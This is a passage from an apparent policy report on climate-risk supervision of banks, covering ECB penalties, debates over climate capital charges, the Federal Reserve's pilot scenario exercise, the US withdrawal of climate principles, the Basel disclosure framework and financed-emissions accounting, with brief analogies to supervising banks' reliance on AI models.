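Crédit Agricole has a stronger case about the timing. In a statement quoted in ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*, the bank described a "purely administrative penalty" that concerned only its response time. It said the ECB had acknowledged that the schedule was very difficult for such a detailed request, and had confirmed that the bank eventually met all the requirements. The ECB's announcement included neither remark. If the bank's account is accurate,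 it paid €7.6m for finishing difficult work in August instead of May. That is severe, but the ECB would have found its next deadline harder to enforce if it had not penalized the delay.

Mondaq's legal commentary *ECB climate related enforcement* advised banks to treat such enforcement as a near-term legal risk, document their efforts to comply and consider early whether to challenge a decision.

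This approach could carry over to AI fairly easily. A supervisor could order a bank to find out which of its services depend on the same few AI models, and penalise it for failing to, without first proving that the dependence is dangerous. The bank would then know more about its own position, but the AI developer would have no new obligation, just as neither climate penalty required an oil company to emit less.

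### Why supervisors held back from a capital charge

Some campaigners wanted the ECB and other authorities to make banks hold more capital against carbon-heavy loans. The most direct way to do this is to raise the loans' risk weights under Pillar 1. In 2020, Finance Watch, a Brussels group that campaigns on financial regulation, proposed a risk weight of 150% for loans to existing fossil fuel production and 1,250% for loans that finance new reserves.

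A risk weight of 150% would raise the minimum capital for a €100m loan from €8m to €12m. A weight of 1,250% would require the bank to fund the entire loan with capital.

Suppose capital costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money. The extra €4m for the 150% weight then costs €320,000 a year, which the bank could recover by raising the interest rate by about a third of a percentage point. The extra €92m for the 1,250% weight costs about €7.4m a year. Few borrowers would pay over seven points more in interest, so most bank lending of this kind would end. A moderate charge would therefore change little. Setting one high enough to stop the lending means assuming that the bank could lose the whole loan. Finance Watch accepted that assumption for new reserves because it believed climate policy would leave them worthless.

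The European Commission had floated the opposite idea in 2017, a lower capital requirement for green loans. Both proposals lacked evidence. Pillar 1 weights are supposed to reflect how often borrowers default and how much banks then lose, but nobody had good records showing that carbon-heavy companies default more often than otherwise similar ones. The NGFS asked banks about this in 2020 and returned to the subject in 2022, but did not establish a general difference. Banks had no common way of labelling a loan green or carbon-heavy, and few had tracked the two groups separately.

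Even with better labels, the problem would have taken a long time to solve, because defaults are rare. If ordinary companies default at a rate of 1% a year and carbon-heavy ones at 1.2%, a researcher needs about 43,000 company-years of data on each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That figure assumes defaults are independent, but they cluster in recessions, so the researcher would need more data. The records would also be a poor guide to the effects of a sudden rise in carbon prices, because they would come from years when most companies paid little or nothing for their emissions. The same objection would apply more strongly to a capital charge for AI, because banks have very little record of losses from AI.

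Some of the better evidence comes from mortgages. In a 2020 Bank of England working paper, Benjamin Guin and Perttu Korhonen found that British borrowers with energy-efficient homes fell into arrears less often than other borrowers. Lower energy bills may leave them more money for the mortgage. But people who buy efficient homes may also be more careful with money in ways that lenders' data don't capture, and in that case a capital discount would reward efficiency even though it wasn't what reduced the arrears.

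The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking standards for the EU, advised in 2023 against introducing a green discount or a carbon surcharge at that stage. It preferred narrower changes, such as having banks consider environmental risks when they value the property that secures a loan. One of its worries was double counting. If a company's credit rating already reflects its climate risk, a surcharge makes the bank hold capital for that risk twice.

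Hugues Chenet, Josh Ryan-Collins and Frank van Lerven argued for acting without the evidence in a 2021 article in *Ecological Economics*. They hold that the uncertainty about climate losses is too deep to turn into reliable probabilities, so waiting for better data amounts to deciding to do nothing. On this view, a supervisor who insists on default records will get them only after the loans have gone bad. That is a serious objection to Pillar 1's reliance on past data. But a supervisor would still have to work out what number to choose, and banks can be expected to contest one that has no data behind it.

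Even people who accept the danger can object to the charge. Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp show in a theoretical paper, *Green Capital Requirements*, that higher capital requirements for carbon-heavy loans can make banks safer without reducing emissions, and may even crowd out clean lending. A bank that runs short of capital drops its least profitable loans, which could be loans to wind farms. Borrowers can also turn to lenders outside the banking system, as Levonian points out, which further weakens the effect on emissions. A precautionary charge is therefore easier to defend as protection for the bank than as climate policy, although much of its support comes from people who want climate policy.

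Supervisors turned to Pillar 2, where they can act on judgement. The ECB said in November 2022 that its climate work had affected the supervisory scores of a small number of banks and, through those scores, their Pillar 2 requirements. Climate has therefore already raised capital requirements in the euro area, though unusually the increase depends on how badly a bank manages the risk. Two banks with identical loans to the same oil companies could face different requirements because only one had studied those loans properly.

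The ECB was bolder as a lender, a role in which it does not have to justify its terms the way a regulator has to justify a rule for everyone. It takes bonds and other assets as security when it lends to banks, and in July 2025 it announced that it would lower the value it places on some company bonds according to their exposure to the shift away from carbon. It planned to base the size of the reduction partly on a climate stress test of its own balance sheet.

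### Changes in practice and in lending

Banks' practices have changed a good deal. Elderson (2025), in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*, recalled that in 2019 fewer than a quarter of euro-area banks had begun to consider how to deal with climate and nature risks. By the 2022 review, more than 80% had concluded that they were materially exposed, up from about half the year before. ESG Today reports that by July 2025 the ECB had also found large increases in advanced practices. Elderson's main reservation was that banks often applied good methods to only some of their loans, countries or types of risk.

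Most of these assessments come from the ECB, which has an interest in reporting success. It wrote in January 2026 that banks were better able to assess climate and nature risks, with continuous follow-up from its supervisors. Neri (2026) gives a similar outside view from Italy in *Sui rischi climatici la Banca centrale europea inizia a passare dalle parole*, linking banks' more structured assessments to the ECB's interventionist approach. Investors and new EU laws were also pushing banks the same way in those years. But the pattern of deadlines suggests that the ECB's pressure mattered. The ECB issued binding decisions to more than twenty banks after the first deadline, and by February 2026 only two had paid a penalty.

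A bank can assess a risk well and still make the same loans. The effect of the ECB's campaign on lending is hard to isolate because all the large banks came under pressure at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. France offers a partial comparison because only some lenders took part in a voluntary climate exercise that its supervisor ran in 2020 and 2021. Larissa Fuchs, Huyen Nguyen, Trang Nguyen and Klaus Schaeck studied the loans that followed and found that participating banks charged higher interest rates to borrowers with high transition risk, but also lent them more. After taking the new loans, borrowers were more likely to commit to cutting their emissions.

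A supervisor could reasonably call that a success because the banks were now charging for a risk they had previously taken on for free, though someone who hoped that stress tests would cut off credit to polluters would call it a failure. The banks had also volunteered, and may have differed from other lenders from the start.

Loan pricing in the wider euro area has moved in the same direction. Carlo Altavilla, Miguel Boucinha, Marco Pagano and Andrea Polo matched the euro area's loan register with emissions data and found that companies with higher emissions paid higher interest rates than others with the same probability of default. Companies that had committed to cutting emissions paid lower rates. Banks have also said in the ECB's lending surveys that climate risk made them stricter with carbon-heavy firms and more lenient with green ones.

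A January 2024 ECB study of 95 banks, which together made about three-quarters of euro-area loans, found that about 90% of the banks faced elevated transition risk because their lending was out of line with the EU's climate goals. Supervision does not seem to have reduced overall lending. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers, supervisors attributed recent trends in company lending mainly to banks' view of risk and to weak demand. Altogether, the evidence points to a modest change in the price of credit for carbon-heavy borrowers, with little sign that banks have withdrawn much of it.

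### Simplification, and climate's place in 2027–29

In 2025, the European Commission began to simplify business rules and proposed to exempt many companies from sustainability reporting, which banks rely on for data about their borrowers. Lawmakers were thus preparing to reduce the supply of this data while the ECB was asking banks for finer detail. ESG News reported that Elderson said the ECB wanted companies with 500 to 1,000 employees to stay under a lighter version of the rules.

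Supervision itself became gentler in places. New EU requirements for 2026 oblige banks to plan for transition risks, but the ECB chose to discuss those plans informally in 2025 and 2026 and begin formal assessments only in 2027. The EBA's draft method for the 2027 EU-wide stress test cuts the data banks must supply by 55% compared with 2025, according to Bion in *2027 banking stress test to incorporate climate risk for first time*.

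The same draft brings climate into the main EU test for the first time, five years after the ECB's own climate exercise. The test covers 63 banks with about 75% of banking assets in the EU and Norway. Its climate module combines a sudden tightening of climate policy with river floods in several countries at once. The EBA keeps this exploratory module separate from the rest of the test, and the module's results will have no direct consequences for the banks.

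Climate has also stayed in the ECB's plans, which the bank revises every year, even though it cut its priorities from three for 2025–27 (ECB, 2024) to two for 2026–28 (ECB, 2025). *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (Donnery and Quagliariello, 2026) lists the climate and nature crises among the forces reshaping the outlook for banks, alongside geopolitics and new technology. The law firm A&L Goodbody describes the planned work as largely following up the shortcomings that remained from the 2022 stress test and thematic review.

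The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on 19 November 2026. The first priority, resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks, covers three vulnerabilities: credit standards, capital, and climate and nature risk (ECB, *Priorities & risks*). Six years after publishing its climate guide, the ECB still wants banks to fix "persistent shortcomings" in how they manage climate and nature risk. The second priority, operational resilience, includes cyber threats and emerging technologies, and the ECB also intends to press banks that have left serious weaknesses in this area unresolved.

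## The United States: climate principles issued in 2023 and withdrawn in 2025

American regulators started later on climate than the Bank of England and the ECB, asked less of banks and then reversed course. Three federal agencies share most of the work of supervising banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks alongside the states. In October 2023 the three agencies published joint principles for managing climate risk at the largest banks. The agencies withdrew the principles two years later, mainly on the ground that ordinary supervision already covered the risk.

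### A hurricane and a carbon price

In 2023, while the principles were still in draft, the Federal Reserve began a pilot exercise with six of the largest American banking groups: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The Fed's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes two modules, one for physical risk and one for transition risk.

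In the physical module, each bank estimated how a severe hurricane in the Northeast would affect its home and commercial property loans there within one year. It then did the same for a disaster of its choice in another region where it had large exposure. The banks picked hurricanes, floods or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest. The Fed set the severity by return period. A 200-year loss, for example, has a 0.5% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The banks assumed the climate of 2050, and in the harshest version they also assumed that no property was insured.

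The transition module covered corporate and commercial property loans over the years 2023 to 2032. Banks compared two NGFS scenarios, one in which governments keep their current policies and one in which a steep rise in carbon prices puts the world on course for net-zero emissions by 2050.

| Scenario | Home loans | Commercial property loans | Company loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast hurricane, 200-year loss, no insurance | +0.1 | +0.4 | not covered |
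| Disaster chosen by the bank, 200-year loss, no insurance | +1.1 | +2.6 | not covered |
| Net zero by 2050, compared with current policies | not covered | +1.0 | +0.3 |

The figures are approximate rises in the average probability of default, in percentage points. They come from the banks' own models, and the Fed did not verify them or publish total losses. A rise of 2.6 points means 26 more defaults in a year for every 1,000 loans in the region. For most commercial property loans, the probability rose by half a point or less, but for about 9% it rose by more than five points, typically because the building stood in the disaster's path.

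The transition results look mild, but the banks regarded both scenarios as orderly. The economy stayed healthy in each, and the scenarios differed little from each other over ten years. The Fed did not include a late and sudden transition, the scenario that had cost British banks most.

The American banks disagreed about individual borrowers, as the British ones had. When a company had borrowed from more than one of the six, the banks' estimates of its transition risk differed by over one percentage point for more than a fifth of the loans, and by over five points for almost 6%.

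Banks often lacked even basic details about a building, such as its age, materials or number of floors, and most used standard national or regional values from outside suppliers instead. All six reported gaps in their insurance records, and only half used actual data on homeowners' policies. They also lacked information about borrowers' emissions and transition plans. Most bought models to fill the gaps but struggled to check them, because the suppliers did not disclose how they worked and there was little historical data to test them against. The banks then fed the results into their existing credit models, which assume that past patterns of default will continue in a different climate.

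The Fed said the pilot had no consequences for banks' capital or supervision, whereas the ECB had used its 2022 climate stress test in scoring banks. The six American banks said they would keep investing in scenario analysis, but they found the risks so uncertain that it was hard to turn the results into everyday tools such as lending limits.

### The principles of October 2023

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions* (2023) applied to institutions with more than $100bn in assets, including foreign banks with American operations of that size. The agencies expected a bank's board to understand how climate change could affect the bank, if necessary over a longer period than the bank normally planned for. Managers were to include material climate risks in the bank's strategy, limits and internal reports,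 and to develop scenario analysis suited to the bank's size.

The agencies then covered the usual risk categories. On credit risk, for example, they suggested that banks look for loans concentrated in exposed regions or industries and consider whether borrowers who normally default independently might start to default together.

The agencies set no deadlines. They turned down requests to make banks support the move to a low-carbon economy, and they stated that banks would still decide which customers to lend to. They said in a footnote that the principles did "not have the force and effect of law" and created no specific requirements.

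The ECB's 2020 guide was not binding either, but the ECB followed it with deadlines and binding decisions. The American agencies said only that they might offer further guidance, and they withdrew their principles within two years.

### The withdrawal

The Fed left the NGFS on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It said the network's work had spread to issues outside the Fed's statutory mandate (Federal Reserve, 2025). *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* (Yung) reports that the Fed's governors voted 5–0 to leave, with two abstaining. The FDIC announced its own exit on 21 January, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

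On 31 March 2025, the OCC withdrew from the principles. Rodney Hood, the acting Comptroller, called them "overly burdensome and duplicative" (OCC, 2025). Examiners work in private, so they could in theory have kept asking banks for the same things. Mayer Brown's *OCC Withdraws Climate Risk Management Principles* (2025) advised that the formal withdrawal should give banks the confidence to push back if they did.

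The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC all announced the end of the principles on 16 October. In *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, they argued that existing safety and soundness standards already required banks to manage their risks effectively, and that separate climate principles "could distract from the management of other potential risks".

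Five of the Fed's seven governors approved the withdrawal, Michael Barr voted against it, and Lisa Cook abstained. Waller's (2025) *Statement on Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* reads in full, "Good riddance." Barr (2025) objected in *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management* that the agencies had offered "literally no evidence" for the decision.

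Barr had a point. *Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (Van Der Weide, Sahni and colleagues, 2025), the short memo in which the Fed's staff recommended the withdrawal, suggested that the principles "may be distracting" large banks from material financial risks. It named no bank that had neglected another risk because of the principles, and it did not estimate their cost. But the agencies had not offered much evidence in 2023 either. They asserted that climate change was likely to affect banks, without estimating by how much.

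### Whether existing standards are enough

The agencies were largely right about their legal powers. Federal law requires them to set safety and soundness standards for insured banks, covering internal controls, credit underwriting, interest rate risk and other matters. If a bank lends heavily on houses in a flood zone and never checks their insurance, an examiner can object to the underwriting without mentioning climate change.

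The argument also follows from treating climate change as a risk driver. If climate damage always reaches a bank as credit risk or operational risk, opponents of separate guidance can argue that the standards for those risks are enough. Waller (2023) had already made this argument in *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller on Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk*. He accepted that climate change was real but denied that its risks were unusual or large enough to deserve special treatment.

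Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, made the fullest case for withdrawal. In *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, Bowman (2025) repeated objections she first made in 2023. The Fed's capital stress test covers two years, while one of its two main liquidity rules covers one year and the other covers 30 days. Bowman considered predictions over much longer periods too speculative to help a bank manage risk. She also expected the principles to burden customers with requests for data and to push some industries towards lenders outside the banking system. She cited the bank failures of spring 2023 as a reason for examiners to concentrate on credit, interest rate and liquidity risk.

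Those failures are weak evidence that climate work distracts supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank lost money on bonds as interest rates rose and then suffered a run by its depositors, seven months before the agencies finished the principles. Its collapse is a good reason to examine interest rate risk properly.

Bowman's argument about time horizons is much stronger, at least against scenarios that run for decades, as the Bank of England's did. It works less well against physical risk. The largest effects in the Fed's own pilot came from disasters that struck within a single year, which is well inside the two years of its capital stress test. (The banks did assume the climate of 2050, so the same disasters today would probably be somewhat milder.)

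Home insurance is one reason a long horizon can matter even to a bank that makes no forecasts for 2050. An American mortgage often runs for thirty years at a fixed rate, but the insurance on the house comes up for renewal every year. If wildfire risk rises, the insurer can raise its price or leave the area, while the bank still holds the loan on its original terms. If a policy lapses, the bank can buy cover on the borrower's behalf, provided somebody will sell it, but the cost makes the mortgage harder to repay. A 200-year disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening in the next year and about a 14% chance of happening at least once in thirty years, assuming the odds don't change.

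An examiner looking at one bank's loans can also miss how climate damage spreads. Lloyd (2025), in *Climate Proofing the Banking System*, argues that supervisors designed their tools for cyclical downturns, whereas climate change combines physical damage, falling asset prices and policy changes that can worsen one another. After a hurricane, a bank may face defaults on homes and shops in the same town while insurers raise prices well beyond the area the storm hit. Ordinary supervision covers concentrated lending, so it would catch some of this risk, but it is less likely to catch a pullback by insurers that affects many banks at once.

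The best evidence against relying on general standards comes from Europe. Euro-area banks already had a duty to assess all their material risks in 2019, but most did not conclude that climate and nature risks were material until the ECB had set specific expectations and checked whether banks were meeting them. Some banks may have reached that conclusion because their supervisor clearly expected it, but the general duty alone had not led most of them to examine these risks.

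American supervisory standards have also narrowed since the withdrawal. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice", a common ground for enforcement against a bank. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from prudent standards and must also have caused, or be likely to cause, material harm to the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026).

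A case such as the ECB's against Crédit Agricole would be hard to bring under standards like these. The ECB could penalise the bank simply because its analysis was late. An American examiner who found the same gap would probably have to show that it was likely to harm the bank, which is difficult without the missing analysis. The same problem would arise with a bank that had never worked out how much it depends on a single AI model.

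### Guidance without a statute

The principles were easy to withdraw because they were guidance rather than a binding rule. To repeal a binding rule, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that can survive a court challenge. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC had taken comments on their drafts of the principles, but said in 2023 that they weren't required to do so for guidance. They withdrew the principles with a two-page notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the withdrawal took effect on publication on 18 November 2025.

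Levonian values the speed of supervision, but new officials can drop a risk as quickly as their predecessors took it up. Congress had passed no law telling the agencies to address climate risk, so new leaders could withdraw the principles without new legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed pressure from Trump and Republican lawmakers.

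The Fed's mandate gave the principles little protection. In *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"*, a speech in Stockholm, Powell (2023) argued that the Fed would weaken the case for its independence if it took on goals that Congress had not given it. He accepted "narrow, but important, responsibilities" for climate-related financial risks, as part of bank supervision. He also pointed out that the Bank of England and the ECB have a secondary duty to support the wider economic policies of the UK government and the EU. The Fed has no equivalent duty.

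Powell supported the principles in October 2023 because, he said, they were "squarely focused on prudent and appropriate risk management" (Powell 2023, *Statement by Chair Jerome H. Powell on Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk*). Two years later he and four other governors voted to withdraw them. The two votes are legally compatible, because the Fed's duty to see that banks manage their material risks allows it to issue separate climate guidance but doesn't require it to.

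Opponents also suspected the Fed of making climate policy through bank supervision. Bowman worried that regulators could use the "opacity of the supervisory process" to do so, a concern that is hard to disprove because most supervision happens in private. Stephen Miran, a Fed governor on leave from Trump's council of economic advisers, said on the day of the withdrawal that involvement in climate change had politicised the central bank, according to American Banker's *Regulators rescind Biden-era climate principles*.

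Supporters of the principles made the opposite accusation. In Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025), Jessye Waxman of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the only relevant change since 2023 was the administration in power. American guidance on AI would be just as exposed to a change of administration if AI became as partisan.

### What remained

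Banks still have to manage material risks, whatever the cause. The law firm Cooley advised them to keep evaluating how climate change might affect their safety and soundness (*Federal Banking Regulators Rescind Guidance on Climate-Related Financial Risks*). Cook (2025) expected large banks to keep monitoring weather-related risks because they would find it useful (*Statement on the Recission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*). Those operating in Britain or the EU also face stricter expectations there, and several banks in the Fed's pilot had already run climate scenarios for foreign supervisors.

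Voluntary commitments have weakened too. American Banker's *What the pullback of U.S. climate guidance means for banks* reports that the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance shortly after the 2024 presidential election. The alliance, whose members had promised to cut the emissions they finance, voted to close in October 2025.

Some states have their own guidance. New York's Department of Financial Services issued climate guidance in December 2023 that was broader than the federal principles. It covers all the banking organisations the state regulates, without the $100bn threshold, as well as mortgage companies and the state-licensed branches of foreign banks, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance* (2024). The guidance took effect immediately, but the department set no timetable for implementing it, according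 to Mayer Brown (2024).

Lloyd thinks states are well placed to take over because they supervise more than 75% of American banks and regulate most insurance, so they can see how insurers' retreat affects local lenders. But that 75% is a share of the number of banks, and most of them are community or regional lenders. The main banks of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo all have national charters, and Lloyd acknowledges that states can't supervise such banks or rewrite capital requirements.

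## Climate disclosure by banks

A supervisor can make banks publish their exposures to climate risk and let investors respond, rather than telling the banks how to manage it. Pillar 3 of the Basel framework works this way, and for a decade regulators tried to extend it to climate change. In 2025 the Basel Committee settled for a disclosure framework that binds a bank only if its country adopts it.

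### Market discipline

Market discipline depends on banks reducing the risks that investors charge them more for, in order to lower their funding costs. Suppose a bank with £20bn of bonds outstanding discloses heavy lending to coal producers. If investors then want an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest, the bank pays £20m more a year once it has refinanced all its bonds. If the coal loans earn only £15m a year and dropping them would remove the extra charge, the bank is better off dropping them.

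Several things can weaken this. Insured depositors have little reason to read a bank's risk report, and bondholders who expect a government rescue have less reason than they should. An investor who holds a five-year bond doesn't need to worry about floods in 2045, which is Carney's horizon problem again. Investors also need comparable figures, and the Basel Committee's *Disclosure of climate-related financial risks* (2023) acknowledged that existing Pillar 3 reports did not provide them for climate.

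### From a task force to bank templates

In his 2015 speech, Carney called for an industry group to design a standard for climate disclosure. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 countries, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) that December. Its 2017 recommendations asked companies of all kinds to describe their governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, including how their strategy would hold up if the world limited warming to 2°C or less. Companies followed these voluntary recommendations selectively. In its last status report, in 2023, the Task Force found that 58% of the public companies it reviewed had made at least five of the eleven recommended disclosures for 2022, but only 4% had made all eleven.

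The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned these recommendations into something closer to accounting rules. It belongs to the same foundation as the body that writes the accounting standards most countries use. Its June 2023 climate standard kept the Task Force's four headings but specified what companies must report alongside their accounts wherever a government adopts it. The Task Force disbanded a few months later.

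The UK relied mainly on these general standards. The PRA expected banks to consider the Task Force's recommendations, and in April 2025 it proposed little more than updating its references to them to cite new UK standards instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Basel Committee’s Voluntary Climate Disclosure Framework*. The PRA worried that overlapping demands from several regulators would make disclosures worse.

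The EU added climate disclosure to its Pillar 3 rules. Starting with data for the end of 2022, large listed banks filled in fixed templates showing their loans by industry, their borrowers' emissions and the energy efficiency of the homes behind their mortgages. They later also reported a Green Asset Ratio, the share of a bank's assets that finances activities the EU classifies as green. Loans to most small companies counted in the total but could not count as green, so a bank that lent mainly to small companies had a low ratio however clean its customers were.

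### The Basel proposal and what survived

The Basel Committee's November 2023 proposal would have set common climate disclosures for large international banks. The Committee had not decided which items to make mandatory, but it proposed leaving three to national discretion. It published the final version on 13 June 2025 as *A framework for the voluntary disclosure of climate-related financial risks*.

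| Item | November 2023 proposal | June 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of Pillar 3, possibly from 1 January 2026 | Voluntary, with no start date |
| Governance, strategy and risk management | Possible mandatory item | Voluntary, for material risks |
| Loans and financed emissions by industry | Possible mandatory item, covering 18 named industries regardless of materiality | Voluntary, for material industries |
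| Loans in places exposed to physical risk | Possible mandatory item | Voluntary |
| Mortgages by energy efficiency | National discretion | Voluntary |
| Emissions per unit of output | National discretion | Voluntary |
| Facilitated emissions | National discretion | Dropped |
| Forward-looking figures | Forecasts, if the bank had made them | Targets, if the bank had published them |
| Transition plan | Any plan the bank had | Only a plan the bank had published |

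Facilitated emissions are the emissions of clients for whom a bank arranges finance without lending the money itself, for instance by selling their bonds to investors.

Apart from making disclosure voluntary, the most important change is limiting it to material industries. Julia Symon of Finance Watch told ESG Today that "different banks will define materiality in different ways". The Committee's reason was consistency with the rest of Pillar 3, which also requires only meaningful information. That argument depends on banks judging materiality well, and the ECB's reviews of their assessments suggest that many did not.

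The final framework does have one feature that is valuable for a risk banks understand poorly. The physical risk template requires a bank to report the loans for which it can't tell whether the location is exposed. Investors would see from a large figure in that row that the bank doesn't know how exposed it is.

Voluntary disclosure can work in theory. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how a firm's silence can reveal bad news. Suppose three banks would lose 1%, 2% and 3% of their capital in a climate shock. If all three stay silent, investors assume each would lose the average, 2%, so the safest bank gains by publishing its figure. Investors then assume an average of 2.5% for the other two, so the middle bank publishes as well, and investors can infer that the remaining bank would lose 3%.

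The argument holds only if investors can check the figures and be sure that each bank has them. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can fail when a silent firm might not have the information. This was plausible for climate risk, since most banks in the ECB's 2022 exercise had no framework for testing it. Investors couldn't tell whether a silent bank was hiding a bad result or had never run the test.

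### American opposition

American regulators objected before the proposal was public. The Star's *Fed blocks tough global climate rules for US banks* (2024), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and about half a dozen unnamed officials, describes an August 2023 letter from the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC. The three agencies asked the Committee to remove the more prescriptive elements, such as financed emissions, and suggested that it was overstepping its mandate. By the end of a February 2024 meeting in Madrid, the Committee had also agreed to stop its Pillar 1 work on climate.

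By September 2024 the Committee had a compromise draft that left every quantitative item to national discretion, as the United States had wanted. The Fed still refused to endorse it, according to The Star's *Fed refuses to back Basel climate plan, leaving talks in limbo* (2024). On 12 May 2025 the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee settled on a voluntary framework. They also told the Committee to prioritize studying extreme weather, as the Committee reported in *Governors and Heads of Supervision reaffirm expectation to implement Basel III* (2025). But they rejected a proposal to dissolve the Committee's climate task force, a step that looked like a further concession to the United States, according to American Banker's *Basel Committee resists US pressure to downplay climate risk*.

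The Trump administration's retreat from climate regulation, which ESG Today links to the American pressure, explains only part of that pressure, because the agencies sent their letter 17 months before Trump returned to office. Michael Barr, who later voted against withdrawing the American climate principles, told other supervisors in September 2023 that the United States had a very narrow mandate, limited to financially material risks. Some officials who wanted banks to manage climate risk therefore supported the objection to mandatory climate disclosure. Like the Fed, some officials at Germany's central bank had been more cautious than the ECB.

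The Committee cannot force countries to adopt its standards, but it checks whether they have applied the mandatory ones consistently. It won't do so for this framework. In *Out With a Whimper* (2025), Mayer Brown therefore expected a minor effect at best in the United States, which does not intend to use the framework, and in Europe, which already had its own rules. Slaughter and May thought it would matter most in countries that had yet to write any. By November 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) had agreed that its further climate work would be on what extreme weather costs banks.

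### Financed emissions

The item that the American agencies singled out, financed emissions, assigns a bank part of the greenhouse gases that its borrowers emit. The usual method comes from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, an industry group:

$$\text{Financed emissions} = \frac{\text{bank's loan}}{\text{company's equity and debt}} \times \text{company's emissions}$$

A bank that has lent £500m to a steelmaker with £5bn of equity and debt funds 10% of the company. If the steelmaker emits 1m tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the bank is assigned 100,000 tonnes of those emissions.

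Borrowers' emissions, added up across a loan book, show which industries account for most of the emissions a bank finances and roughly where a carbon tax would hurt its customers. Investors can also use them to check whether a bank is on course to meet a target it has published. The Basel Committee suggested only that borrowers' emissions "could be considered an indicator" of transition risk, if read in context.

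To see why the context matters, suppose the bank has also lent £500m to a second steelmaker of the same size, with the same emissions. The first makes £300m of profit a year and the second £30m. A new carbon tax of £50 a tonne costs each £50m, if neither cuts its emissions or raises its prices. The first still earns £250m, but the second loses £20m. The bank might raise its estimated probability of default from 1% to 1.5% for the first company and from 1% to 15% for the second. If it would lose 40% of either loan in a default, its expected loss rises by £1m on the first loan and £28m on the second, even though its financed emissions are 100,000 tonnes for each.

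The emissions figure also doesn't reflect the length of a loan, though a bank that will be repaid next year has much less to fear from a carbon tax in 2031. The Basel template helps by showing the maturity and credit quality of loans beside the emissions. The figure doesn't measure physical risk either. A hotel on an eroding coast emits very little, but the bank could lose most of what it has lent.

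Financed emissions can also change without any change in pollution. For listed companies, the method uses the market value of the shares. If the first steelmaker's equity and debt rise to £10bn because its share price rose, the bank's share of the emissions halves to 50,000 tonnes. A bank can also cut its figure by selling the loan to a private fund. If it instead lends the steelmaker more money to replace a coal furnace, its figure rises until the cleaner furnace is running.

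Banks can count some of their borrowers' emissions twice. An oil company's Scope 3 emissions, those from its suppliers and customers, include emissions from the fuel an airline burns. The same emissions fall under the airline's Scope 1, which covers direct emissions from its own operations, so a bank that lends to both companies reports them twice. The Basel framework has a separate column for Scope 3, so readers can at least see how large the overlap might be. Banks may also use estimates when borrowers don't report their emissions.

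### Risk to the bank and harm by the bank

Financed emissions were first used to measure a bank's contribution to climate change, and regulators then started using them to indicate risk to the bank. These two uses correspond to the two parts of what EU law calls double materiality: impact materiality, which covers a company's effects on people or the environment, and financial materiality, which covers matters that could affect the company's own finances.

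A government-guaranteed loan to a coal plant may do great harm at almost no risk to the bank, while a mortgage on a house in a flood zone does very little harm but may be a bad risk. The EU's general reporting law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), covers both harm and financial risk. The ISSB's standards concentrate on financial risk, as Pillar 3 does. In its *Draft Implementing Technical Standards amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3172* (2026), the EBA explains that the CSRD addresses sustainability, whereas the banking rules address financial stability.

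The treatment of facilitated emissions shows how much a purely financial view can leave out. Mayer Brown notes that critics had argued these emissions were a poor guide to a bank's performance or risk. From a supervisor's point of view the critics were largely right, because a bank that arranges a £1bn bond for an oil company collects a fee and need not hold any of the debt. But to somebody who wanted to know what the bank had helped to finance, that bond would matter more than most of its loans.

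Market discipline has the same limit, because creditors have no financial reason to charge a bank more for harms that never cause it losses. Banks' disclosures about their use of AI would miss such harms too, but some AI laws require transparency from the developers themselves.

### What disclosure has changed

The best evidence that mandatory disclosure changes investment comes from France. A law that took effect in 2016 required institutional investors such as insurers and funds, but not banks, to report their climate exposure. In *Showing off cleaner hands* (2021), Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoît Nguyen compared the securities these investors held with those held by French banks and by financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area. The investors that had to report cut their financing of fossil fuel companies by about 40% relative to the others. However, other investors could buy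 what they sold, and the study did not measure emissions.

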